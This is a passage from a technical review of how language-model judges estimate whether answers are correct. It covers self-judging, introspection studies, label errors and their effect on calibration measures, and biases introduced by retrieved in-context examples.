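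Relevant examples were also easy to find in these tests, because Xiao and colleagues searched a record of answers to other questions from the same benchmark. A company that has just added a new type of question to its product would have no such record, and the nearest past answers might be only loosely related. When the researchers trained a correctness model on MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA, it ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105 instead of 0.023. They didn't test whether calibration also worsens when the retrieved examples come from a different benchmark.

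A search for work from mid-2025 onwards found no replication of either study, no experiment that varied the number of matched examples, and none that used a current frontier model as the judge. The closest work is by Yang and colleagues, who used three examples from the same benchmark as the test questions but don't mention choosing the examples by similarity.

It is hard to predict how much a frontier model would gain. It should be better at deciding which past answers are relevant, but it can also check more answers without help, which leaves less for the examples to add. In the existing results, the larger Qwen3 judge gained more than the smaller one on MMLU but less in AUROC on TriviaQA. The gains would probably be largest on questions the frontier model can't answer reliably, so a test should report results for those questions separately from results for questions that are easy for the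 model.

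## Must the judge be the model that gave the answer?

In the experiments on code, GPT-3.5 judged its own completions, while in the tests on general questions, Qwen3 models judged answers from Llama and Gemma models. On one view, a model should judge itself because it has internal information about its own reliability, such as a trace of whether it recalled a fact or guessed. On another, any model with knowledge of the subject can judge the answers if it also has the target model's record of correct and incorrect answers.

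### Predicting success from the question alone

A fair test has to separate a model's knowledge of itself from its knowledge of the subject. A judge that is better at chemistry will catch more chemistry mistakes, whichever model made them, and this could hide a weaker model's knowledge of itself. Xiao and colleagues therefore ran their comparison with and without showing the judge the answer. Without the answer, the judge has nothing to check, so knowledge of the subject helps much less, and a model with knowledge of itself should be better than other models at predicting whether its own answer is correct.

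They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU.

| Judge | Target model | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, answer shown | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | .776 | .747 | .807 | .788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | .782 | .753 | .844 | .875 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | .828 | .732 | .844 | .784 |
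| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | .831 | .763 | .846 | .838 |

Llama predicted its own success from the question alone with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These similar accuracies are limited evidence because always predicting "correct" would have done as well as either judge. Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly. AUROC is more informative, and it also shows no advantage for Llama in judging itself.

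Qwen did predict itself better than Llama predicted it, but Qwen may simply be the better judge. Averaging the two comparisons cancels out general skill:

$$\text{self-advantage} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(A_{LL} - A_{QL}) + (A_{QQ} - A_{LQ})\bigr],$$

where $A_{QL}$ is the AUROC of Qwen judging Llama, and so on. For the question-only test this gives about 0.013. Two pairs of smaller models in the same paper give 0.009 and 0.005. All three are positive, but they are no larger than the noise. What appears to be the same setup, Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself, produced an AUROC of 0.719 in one of the paper's tables and 0.730 in another.

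An older experiment gives almost the same figure. Kadavath and colleagues took two models with the same architecture but different training text, and trained each to predict from a trivia question whether each of the two models would know the answer. Both predicted the first model's answers equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. For the second model's answers, the second model had an AUROC of 0.872 and the first had 0.846. Averaged over the two models, the self-advantage is again 0.013. In these tests, models showed little if any inside knowledge of whether they would be right.

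### Judging an answer on the page

With the answer shown, Qwen judged Llama's answers considerably better than Llama did, and the self-advantage became slightly negative. Even an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, trained on Llama3-70B's answers, matched Llama's judgement of its own answers, with an accuracy of 80.4% and an AUROC of 0.803. On Qwen2.5-72B's answers, the small judge had an AUROC of only 0.776, compared with 0.838 for Qwen2.5-72B itself. A model judging another model's answers therefore has to be good enough at the subject.

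Within a single model family, the judge's size also mattered more than whether it had given the answer. Xiao and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models of three sizes to judge one another, and the largest was the most accurate on answers from all three. The smallest judged its own answers correctly 68.7% of the time, while the largest judged those same answers correctly 83.1% of the time.

Training might have overwritten any information a model had about itself, so the researchers also compared five untrained models. Each cell below is an AUROC, with self-judgements in bold.

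| Target model | Mistral-7B as judge | Qwen2.5-7B as judge | Llama3.1-8B as judge | Qwen3-8B as judge | Gemma3-4B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | **.633** | .758 | .742 | .844 | .736 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .553 | **.695** | .720 | .823 | .693 |
| Llama3.1-8B | .532 | .679 | **.717** | .819 | .678 |
| Qwen3-8B | .506 | .710 | .716 | **.794** | .633 |
| Gemma3-4B | .520 | .727 | .677 | .822 | **.587** |

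Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every target, but it judged its own answers least well. The average is 0.685 for self-judgements and 0.694 for the rest. The comparison is balanced because each model appears once as judge and once as target among the self-judgements.

A model that judges its own answers tends to accept its mistakes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much more often the answers a judge approved were right than answers overall. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and an outside judge approves 54 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. Then 77% of the approved answers are right, a gain of 17 points. If the model itself approves the same 54 right answers but 32 wrong ones, the gain is only 3 points.

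Lu and colleagues found that judges from a different model family produced the largest gains and self-judging the smallest. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to approve their own wrong answers. Judges helped less when their answers were more like the target's. One reason may be that some recent models already check their work while answering, so asking them to check it again adds little. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers, compared with 1 or 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The judges gave yes/no verdicts and had no record to consult, so the study tests whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones, not whether they are calibrated.

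### Overconfidence in one's own answers

A model also becomes more confident when an answer appears to be its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models an MMLU question with one of its four options as the answer, presented either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They asked how likely the answer was to be correct, and repeated this for all four options.

Stated percentages were 18.1 points higher on average across six open models when the answer appeared as the model's own. P(True) was 15.8 points higher, and ratings on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high" were 26.8 points higher. For GPT-5.2 the differences were 11.2, 7.6 and 22.2 points. The effect varied a lot between models, and for stated percentages it was 1.5 points with Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 with Qwen3 30B. The effect also appeared on school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions,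 and MMLU questions without listed options.

The models hadn't chosen these answers, so the experiment measures the effect of making an answer look like the model's own. The answer's position in the conversation and the wording both changed, the latter from "the answer" to "your answer", so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as if the user had supplied it, which lowered ECE by 10 to 26 points depending on how they asked for confidence. That range probably overstates the benefit, because most of the options they tested were wrong. Answers that a model chose itself may be mostly right, and lowering confidence in them by the same amount could make the judge underconfident. They report no AUROC for either way of presenting the answer, so it is unclear whether the change helps a judge tell right answers from wrong ones.

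Xiao and colleagues already do something similar, because their prompts never refer to the response as "your answer". Their self-judging results should therefore contain little of this bias. Someone who asks a chatbot how sure it is of its last reply can expect worse results.

### The case for inside knowledge

Some experiments do find that models have information about themselves that outsiders can't work out. In the best known, *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own replies, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. They trained GPT-4o to predict the same features of Llama's replies. Llama was right 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o 31.8%, although GPT-4o was the stronger model. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o was right 49.4% of the time and Llama 36.6%.

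This is consistent with the results on correctness. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out what it would reply and then reads off the feature. That is enough to find the second character, but whether a reply is true depends on the world as well as on the model. Any judge given the answer can also see what the model replied. The advantage of self-prediction also disappeared on a task closer to judging reliability, which was to predict whether Llama would abandon an answer if challenged. Llama was 74.5% accurate and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate.

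Other recent studies concern different kinds of self-knowledge. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would act. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, on one of nine sentences and asked it to identify which one. It was right 89.6% of the time in the best setting, but they warn that such success may not extend to judging how reliable answers are. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined tests in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well, so the models may not have been introspecting at all.

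The most direct challenge comes from Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from a question whether a target model would answer it correctly. Some probes read the target's activations and others read a different model's. Over all the questions, using the target's own activations gave no consistent advantage, which agrees with Xiao and colleagues. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Information in the other model's activations about its own correctness would therefore also predict the target's correctness well, and this could hide any information that each model has only about itself.

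So they looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the target's own activations now did better, typically by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, but they had no advantage on mathematics. This may be because models differ in which facts they have memorised, while a hard calculation is hard for all of them.

This is good evidence that some inside knowledge of correctness exists, but the signal is weak. The published differences imply that even the target's own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed factual questions. The comparison also puts the outside model at a disadvantage, because its own success on these questions is always the opposite of the target's, so a signal that usually helps is misleading here. In ordinary use a judge faces all the questions, and across those the target's advantage is close to zero.

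### Whose record, and which judge?

If another model can judge answers as well as the model that gave them, it should also be able to make equally good use of the record. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this for behaviour in general, using evaluations of bias, flattery, rule-breaking and ability. They showed models their own measured behaviour in some situations and asked them to predict it in others. The average correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.19, compared with 0.28 when an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, made predictions from the same records. Models did no better with their own history than with another model's.

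Whether one model's record can help in judging another is a harder question. Of the four kinds of information in labelled examples, two should carry over completely. A fact in an answer marked "correct" is true whichever model gave it, and the marking standard is the same if the same grader applied it. How often a model succeeds on each type of question should mostly carry over too. On Blandfort and Pawar's test of ability, a model's results had a correlation of 0.83 with the average results of other models, because largely the same subjects are hard for different models.

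One model's base rate of correct answers doesn't carry over to another model. Suppose a judge starts at 60% and Model T got two of the five examples right. By the adjustment formula with $s = 5$, the judge should move to 50%. If the examples instead come from a stronger model that got four of the five right, the judge will move to 70%.

Most of what these trained correctness models learned was not specific to one target. Removing the target's name, as described earlier, lowered the accuracy of a model trained on eight targets by less than three points. The version without names still did better than a model trained on the single target's record, though it had eight times as many labelled answers to learn from. An eight-target model also ranked the answers of Phi-3-mini, which was not one of the eight, better than a model trained on Phi-3-mini's own record did (0.876 against 0.853).

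These results come from training on thousands of labels from several models. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Spiess and colleagues tried retrieving five examples from another model's record. When a new version of a model replaces an old one, the old record is probably still worth using, as long as the prompt includes which version gave each answer and someone labels enough new answers to check whether the base rate has changed.

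The judge should be whichever affordable model is most accurate on the subject, preferably one from a different family than the target. If the target is the strongest model available, it may still be the best judge of its own answers, but the prompt should present them as another model's work. A weaker judge from another family could be worth testing alongside it, because it is less likely to make the same mistakes.

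## Who decides what counts as correct, and what do wrong labels do?

In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, a model that had the reference answers produced the labels, although the judge's prompt describes them as coming from people. In their acknowledgements, Xiao and colleagues thank one person for helping to validate this grading model, but they don't report how often its labels were wrong.

The grading model's task was easier than the judge's. On MMLU, it only had to identify the option a response gave as its final answer and compare that with the answer key. On TriviaQA, it had to decide whether two names or phrases meant the same thing. It would be most likely to make mistakes when a response hedged between two options. Any error in the answer key would also carry over into the labels.

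The same method produced the labels for the retrieved examples and the test cases. If the grading model tended to reject correct answers that took an unusual form, a judge could learn from the examples to do the same, and score better on the test without getting any better at recognising correct answers. This could explain some of the measured gain.

### Four sources of labels

Each common way of labelling answers makes its own kinds of mistake.

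| Source of the label | Correct answers it may reject | Wrong answers it may accept |
|---|---|---|
| People | Unfamiliar or hard to follow | Fluent and confident |
| A model with the reference answer | In an unexpected form | Mention the reference answer without settling on it |
| Exact match with a reference | Any that differ from the reference | None, if the reference is right |
| Software tests | Code that fails an unreliable test | Code with a fault that no test covers |

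Human labels aren't always the best. According to *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers' preferences on harder tasks are a poor guide to whether an answer is factually and logically correct. A record of difficult questions therefore needs expert graders or reference answers.

A grading model without a reference answer is a doubtful substitute. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, point out that such models' verdicts correlate strongly with people's preferences about style, but that it is unclear how accurately they judge correctness. The grading model would also be doing the same job as the judge, so if both were wrong about the same thing, the labelled examples would confirm the judge's mistake.

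### The same code under two standards

Spiess and colleagues labelled GPT-3.5's completions on DyPyBench in two ways. About 33% passed all the project's tests, and about 24% exactly matched the original programmer's line. About half of the completions that passed the tests did not match the original. Of the exact matches, 6.89% failed a test. The researchers traced these failures to "flaky" tests, which can pass or fail on the same code depending on network conditions or the order in which they run.

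These figures are not consistent with one another. If only 6.89% of the exact matches had failed, about a third of the passing completions would have differed from the original, not half. The numbers do fit if 6.89% is a share of all completions, which gives this breakdown:

| | Passed all tests | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the original line | 17% | 7% |
| Differed from it | 16% | 60% |

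On this reading, 7 of the 24 exact matches (29%) failed. That is a high error rate for labels, since the original code was presumably correct. It is plausible because a completion had to pass every test in its project, so a single broken test could fail all the completions from that project. In previous work, 19 of the 50 projects had test failures.

Some of the gain from matched examples on DyPyBench may therefore have come from labels that showed which projects had unreliable tests rather than which completions were good. Repeating the experiment without the 19 projects would show how much of the gain remains.

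The choice of standard can also change which confidence measure looks useful. Spiess and colleagues multiplied the probabilities GPT-3.5 gave to each token of its completion and used the product as a confidence measure. After rescaling, it had a skill score of 0.07 when the labels came from tests and 0.38 when they came from exact match. The other two models they tested showed the same pattern. This is probably because token probabilities reflect how predictable a line is, which is more closely related to whether the original programmer wrote it than to whether it works.

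A judge that learns from labels becomes calibrated to whichever standard produced them. On DyPyBench, its average confidence should be about 24% with exact-match labels and about 33% with test labels. But 40% of the completions either matched the original or passed the tests, so both figures may be too low for a programmer who wants to know whether the code is sound. Labels based on whether users accept a completion would set a different standard again, because people sometimes accept faulty code.

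Widely used benchmarks also contain errors. When Spiess and colleagues prepared the MBPP benchmark for use, they removed about 75 problems (about 8%) whose reference solutions failed the supplied tests, leaving 880. Some of the removed problems had faulty code or tests, while others may only have needed software or computing time that the researchers' setup lacked. A correctness record that included such problems could label good solutions as wrong.

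### What label errors do to the measures

Suppose that a share $e$ of labels is flipped at random. Answers that are correct at a true rate $p$ will then appear to be correct at the rate

$$p_{\text{label}} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e.$$

With $e = 0.1$, a true rate of 80% appears as 74%, 95% appears as 86%, and 20% appears as 26%. Every rate moves towards 50%, so a judge perfectly calibrated to these labels is underconfident about answers that are probably right and overconfident about those that are probably wrong.

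Conversely, a judge that correctly gives 80% to a group of answers will seem 6 points overconfident. Even with $e = 0.05$, the apparent error is 3 points, about as large as the entire ECE of some of Xiao and colleagues' trained correctness models. An ECE that low shows that a model's confidence closely matches the labels, but that confidence can match the truth as closely only if nearly all the labels are right.

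Label errors are rarely symmetric. If a grader rejects a share $a$ of correct answers and accepts a share $b$ of wrong ones, then

$$p_{\text{label}} = p(1-a) + (1-p)b, \qquad p = \frac{p_{\text{label}} - b}{1 - a - b}.$$

The second formula recovers the true base rate if someone has checked a sample of labels by hand to estimate $a$ and $b$. For example, if 74% of answers are labelled correct, and the check shows that the grader rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, the true rate is (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 72%. The two kinds of error almost cancel out in the base rate, but a fifth of the wrong answers are still recorded as correct.

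Random errors do more damage to AUROC than to the base rate. Take 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct, and flip 10% of the labels. The record now has 740 answers labelled "correct", of which 20 are wrong, and 260 labelled "wrong", of which 80 are correct. Fewer than 3% of the "correct" labels are mistaken, compared with 31% of the "wrong" ones. If the errors are unrelated to the judge's confidence, the measured AUROC is

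$$A_{\text{label}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(\alpha - \beta),$$

where $A$ is the true AUROC, $\alpha$ is the share of answers labelled "correct" that really are correct, and $\beta$ is the share of answers labelled "wrong" that are in fact correct. Here $\alpha$ is 0.97 and $\beta$ is 0.31, so a true AUROC of 0.85 appears as about 0.73.

Any difference in AUROC between two judges shrinks by the same factor, here about a third. Random label errors in a test set therefore hide part of any improvement from retrieved examples. Systematic errors, like those from a broken test that fails a whole project, can make the improvement look larger than it is, because similar past cases share the error and help the judge predict it.

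### Wrong labels in the prompt

If 10% of the labels in a record are wrong, a set of five retrieved examples has a 41% chance of containing at least one wrong label. Each wrong label moves the judge's confidence by 10 percentage points under the adjustment formula with $s = 5$. These errors partly cancel over many cases, so when the true success rate is 80%, they lower the judge's confidence by 3 points on average.

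The examples labelled "wrong" need the most checking. When the target model is usually right, these labels are rare, so they strongly influence the judge, and a large share of them may be mistaken. In the example above, checking the 260 answers labelled "wrong" would correct 80 of the 100 errors.

The experiments with random and reversed labels, described earlier, don't settle how much errors in correctness labels matter. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Spiess and colleagues deliberately flipped any of their labels. An easy way to find out would be to flip 5, 10 and 20% of the labels in the record and score the judge against the original labels.

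### Examples graded by people

Some researchers have given model judges examples that people had graded. For *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,124 questions about the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and put them to four chatbots. Two of the researchers then marked the 4,496 responses as aligned with the Declaration, partially aligned, misaligned or not applicable. For example, they marked a response as misaligned if it accepted medical experiments on a death-row prisoner who had volunteered.

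Four models then judged the responses. One version of the prompt described the Declaration's principles, and another added four graded examples, a clear and a borderline case each of aligned and misaligned responses. The examples didn't change between judgements, so the experiment doesn't test retrieval.

The main comparison left out responses that people marked as partially aligned or not applicable. In the table, precision is the share of responses the judge flagged as misaligned that people also marked as misaligned, and recall is the share of responses people marked as misaligned that the judge flagged. Weighted F1 combines precision and recall for both labels into one score, where 1 is perfect. Each cell gives the result without examples, then with them.

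| Judge | Precision | Recall | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | .796 → .818 | .898 → .883 | .890 → .898 |
| Grok-4-1-fast | .850 → .862 | .791 → .765 | .885 → .881 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | .822 → .860 | .820 → .812 | .883 → .895 |
| Fanar-C-2-27B | .873 → .794 | .257 → .452 | .816 → .862 |

The examples made little difference to the first three judges. With them, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 20 more of the 3,356 responses, Gemini on 42 more and Grok on 11 fewer. Fanar, a model developed in Qatar, missed three quarters of the misaligned responses without the examples and just over half with them. Its figures cover only about 2,200 responses because its safety filter blocked the rest, which were disproportionately misaligned.

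The examples mainly changed how readily each judge flagged a response. Fanar flagged more, and the other three flagged fewer. Half of the examples were misaligned, compared with a third of the test cases, so a judge that used the examples to estimate the base rate should have moved towards flagging half. Only Fanar moved in that direction, and it still flagged only 11% of responses.

Raad and colleagues also gave the judges 711 responses that people had marked as partially aligned, and made them choose between the two main labels. Without examples, GPT-4o-mini called 62% of the responses misaligned and Fanar called 9% misaligned. With four examples, those rates changed to 59% and 24%. The four judges stayed in the same order from strictest to most lenient, so four examples were not enough to make them apply a common standard.

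These results measure agreement with people, not calibration, because the judges gave a label and a severity rating from 1 to 9 but no probability.

Written rules can sometimes convey a marking standard without any examples. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) had models rate a shop chatbot's replies on five-point scales and compared the ratings with people's. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. On toxicity, giving the models the human graders' full guideline instead of a short description of the scale raised alpha from −0.40 to 0.76 for Qwen 3.5 9B and from −0.54 to 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B.

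Part of Llama's problem was that it partly reversed the scale, on which 5 meant *not* toxic. The guideline had mixed effects on ratings of bias and personalization. In Raad and colleagues' experiment, adding the Declaration's principles to the prompt hardly helped the three stronger judges, perhaps because they had already learned them. A written rule should help most when the judge couldn't infer the standard without it. For the database queries described earlier, telling the judge that only an exact match counts might partly replace labelled examples.

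### When graders disagree

Raad and colleagues' two graders checked their labels by each marking 135 responses that the other had already marked. They gave the same label to 81.9% of the 270 responses. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises a disagreement more when the labels are further apart, was 0.80. Many of the hardest decisions were between "partially aligned" and "misaligned". The main test left out the borderline cases, so the judges' higher agreement there doesn't show that they were more reliable than people.

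Agreement between graders gives a rough idea of how many labels are wrong. If two graders make independent errors on a share $e$ of yes/no labels, they agree on

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

of them. With $e = 0.1$ this is 82%, so a rate of agreement that sounds respectable can go with one wrong label in ten. Graders who share a misconception will agree more often than this and still be wrong.

A single label does not show whether the raters disagreed. Janusko and colleagues had three people rate each chatbot reply, then averaged the ratings and rounded the result, so a reply rated 3, 3 and 3 got the same target label as one rated 1, 3 and 5.

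A correctness record could keep the split among graders instead of only the majority label. Suppose all three graders accepted two of the five retrieved answers, and two of the three accepted each of the others. Majority labels would count all five answers as correct. Counting each answer by the share of graders who accepted it gives $m = 4$. With a starting confidence of 80% and $s = 5$, the adjustment formula gives 80%, compared with 90% for the majority labels. The prompt could also state that two of three graders accepted an answer.

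Whether to keep the split depends on why the graders disagreed. If they disagree about the year of a historical event, at least one of them is wrong, and someone should look up the year and correct the label. But there may be no fact that settles whether a summary is good enough. In that case, the judge's percentage has to mean the chance that a grader would accept the answer. If two out of three graders would accept it, the right confidence is about 67%.

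## When do the examples mislead the judge?

Examples can mislead the judge even when all their labels are correct, because the search finds past questions with similar wording, and questions that differ by a single word can differ greatly in difficulty.

### One word apart

Suppose someone asks Model T who was the eighth person to walk on the Moon, and it answers David Scott. The correct answer is James Irwin, and Scott was the seventh. The search returns five past questions about the Moon landings, such as who walked there first and who walked there second. Model T got all five right, since nearly every text on the subject names Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin. With $s = 5$, the adjustment formula would move a judge from 60% to (3 + 5) / 10 = 80% and raise its squared error from 0.36 to 0.64.

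The formula fails here because the examples are much easier than the current case. If Model T gets 40% of questions about the later astronauts right, examples like these raise the judge's expected squared error from 0.28 to 0.40.

Negation can have the same effect. "Which of these planets has rings?" and "Which of these planets has no rings?" share nearly all their words, but a model that picks the planet it most associates with rings will get only the first one right. Adding "no" may hardly change the embedding of a whole entry, and the grading instructions repeated in every entry of Xiao and colleagues' record probably make all the entries look more alike. Xiao and colleagues don't report how often their search returned misleading neighbours.

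*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides related evidence from agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. The agents retrieved their own past cases as examples, and some cases kept turning up for similar-looking tasks without helping. Deleting cases that had been retrieved several times with poor average results raised accuracy from 38.9 to 42.7% on questions about health records and from 63.3 to 67.7% on identifying network attacks, but hardly changed the success rate of a driving agent. Deletion needs reliable feedback. When a language model decided which results were poor, both for adding cases and for deleting them, deletion lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7 to 53.1%.

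A correctness record could use a similar rule, dropping entries that regularly appear in prompts where the judge's squared error is higher with examples than without. Each prompt contains five entries, so it would take many cases to work out which entry raised the error.

### Searching by more than wording

Another remedy is to improve the search itself. He, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *N2C2*, classified product reviews in several languages by comparing them with labelled English ones. They trained a small extra layer that moves reviews with the same label closer together and reviews with different labels further apart. The nearest reviews then vote, and closer ones count for more. With correctness labels, the basic version of this vote would be

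$$\hat{q} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, e^{-d_i/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{-d_i/\tau}},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to past answer $i$, $c_i$ is its label, and $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose the nearest answer is wrong and at distance 0.1, and four correct ones are at distance 0.6. With $\tau = 0.25$, the estimate is 35% rather than the unweighted 80%.

Weighting by distance alone would not help in the Moon case, where the most misleading questions are the closest in wording. The trained layer would have to learn that the difference between "first" and "eighth" matters a lot. Separating easy questions from hard ones may be more difficult than separating praise from complaints.

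He and colleagues also considered the model's confidence in each neighbour's label, and let the number of neighbours vary down to zero so that the method could ignore the stored reviews when none was relevant. Their method was more accurate and had lower ECE than ordinary in-context learning, but they tested it only on sentiment.

An untested option that needs less compute is to store with each entry the judge's confidence when it sees no examples, and to prefer neighbours whose stored confidence is close to its confidence in the current answer. The judge would have been nearly certain about Armstrong and Aldrin, so a search for answers it rated at about 60% would skip them.

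### Copying a neighbour's label

A very close match can also mislead the judge. *Z-ICL* (2022) describes a "copying effect", in which a model tends to repeat the label of an example nearly identical to the current case, even if that label is wrong.

Copying an example's label can be harmful even when the label is right. Suppose the judge is assessing the answer "David Scott" to the question about the eighth astronaut, and the record contains the same question with the answer "James Irwin", marked "yes". The example shows that "David Scott" must be wrong, but a judge that copies the label will approve that answer.

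A single match does not always have this much influence. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, one exact copy of the test case did not make models reliably repeat its label, but four copies did. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned with only similar examples in their prompts copied labels more blindly than models fine-tuned with contrasting ones. Adding a less similar example to a judge's prompt might therefore help too, although that study changed the models' training, not just their prompts.

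### The most common label and the last one

Models can also favour a label without copying any particular example. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 leaned towards the label that most examples have (*majority-label bias*) and towards the labels near the end of the prompt (*recency bias*). The correction with an "N/A" placeholder described earlier comes from the same research, but it doesn't always help calibration. When He and colleagues tried it on reviews in four languages, ECE got worse in almost all of them.

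Majority-label bias still affects judges. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B mark answers to questions about videos, given the reference answer and four labelled examples. They kept 200 answers from each of two test sets fixed, changed the examples, and compared the number of answers the judge accepted with the number people accepted.

| Labels of the four examples | Accepted on NExT-QA | Accepted on MSVD-QA |
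|---|---|---|
| One "yes", three "no" | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two of each, first set | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Two of each, second set | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| Three "yes", one "no" | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| People's verdicts, for comparison | 56.5% | 63.5% |

The judge became far too lenient when most of the examples were labelled "yes", but it didn't become too strict when most were labelled "no". Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards "yes", so the "no" labels first had to cancel that lean. The evidence is weak because only one set of examples had three "yes" labels, and that set also had a different mix of question types. In a separate test with a single example, though, a "yes" example again led to higher scores than a "no" example, by 5.1 points on one test set and 7.4 on the other.

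Correctness records usually contain mostly "yes" labels, so examples drawn from them could make an overconfident judge even more overconfident. This effect evidently didn't dominate in Xiao and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-32B, where the examples reduced ECE every time.

In other recent results, the bias also persists but varies between models. *BiasICL* (2025) reports that models reading medical images diagnosed disease more often as the share of examples showing disease rose, almost in proportion. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), the bias is weaker in larger and instruction-tuned models.

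The evidence on recency is more mixed. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that some components of small open models favour late examples while others cancel this effect, so order has no effect on average. When the researchers disabled the components that cancel it, the models favoured whichever label came last. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) reports recency effects 43% stronger on tasks where models have little prior knowledge. A judge may therefore be more sensitive to the order of the labelled examples when it can't check an answer itself and needs those examples most.

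The order of the examples can change individual results even without a consistent preference for the last label. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models, but not the largest commercial ones, on classification, mathematics and general questions. Reordering the examples changed accuracy by about 2.0 points (one standard deviation), and replacing them all changed it by 2.3. For GPT-5 Nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. The best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than a random order on another, so averaging a judge's confidence over two or three orders is probably safer than looking for an ideal one.

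### Five "no" labels in a row

If the target model is right 80% of the time, five random examples will all be labelled "no" only about once in 3,000 sets. If the examples are matched to a type of question that the model gets right 30% of the time, all five will be "no" in 17% of sets. All-"no" sets of matched examples will therefore occur mostly where the target model is weak, so the judge should lower its confidence when it sees one.

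The judge may lower its confidence too far. With $s = 5$, the adjustment formula lowers a confidence of 80% to 40%. Suppose the judge instead continues the pattern in the examples and gives every answer on the subject a confidence of 5%. If 30% of those answers are correct, its expected squared error is 0.27, compared with 0.22 at 40%.

No study covered here has tested a judge of correctness with examples that all have the same label. Ahmad and colleagues found no harm when three of the four labels were "no", but they didn't test all four. In Liu's experiments on small models, described earlier, accuracy was much worse when all eight labels agreed than when seven did.

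The five labels may also amount to less evidence than they seem to. Suppose Model T has the wrong date for one treaty, and all five examples depend on that date but the current question doesn't. A standard correction for related observations is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the examples' outcomes beyond what their shared question type explains. With $k = 5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the five examples are worth only 1.7 independent ones, and the confidence should fall from 80% to 60%, not 40%.

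Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the labels in a judge's prompt. That makes sense for a judge that has the reference answer, but it would deprive a correctness judge of information about how often the target model succeeds on this type of question. To keep that information, the prompt could show a balanced set and state the real count separately, for example that four of the twenty most similar past answers were correct. The search could also skip entries nearly identical to one already chosen.

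### When more examples make calibration worse

Adding examples can initially make calibration worse. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind PACE-LM, gave LLaMA-30B up to eight randomly chosen examples. The middle columns below show ECE by the number of examples.

| Task | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Accuracy, none → 8 |
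|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | .261 | .043 | .049 | .049 | .047 | .370 → .855 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | .083 | .163 | .139 | .112 | .080 | .607 → .964 |
| Whether one statement follows from another (CB) | .069 | .312 | .216 | .192 | .181 | .500 → .796 |
| Everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) | .048 | .232 | .290 | .283 | .289 | .356 → .653 |

On film reviews, the first example nearly doubled ECE, and it took eight examples to bring ECE back to its level with none. On everyday reasoning, ECE was still higher with eight examples than with none. On news topics, by contrast, one example greatly reduced ECE.

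The low ECEs without examples are less impressive than they look. LLaMA was right only 61% of the time on film reviews, where guessing would give about 50%, so its low confidence was appropriate. The examples taught it the task, but on some tasks its confidence then matched its accuracy less closely.

Varied examples worked much better than repeated ones. LLaMA-7B was 95.4% accurate with an ECE of 0.064 when the prompt contained eight different film reviews, but 82.0% accurate with an ECE of 0.111 when it repeated one review and its label. Retrieving five examples with nearly the same content may also make the judge less accurate and less well calibrated.

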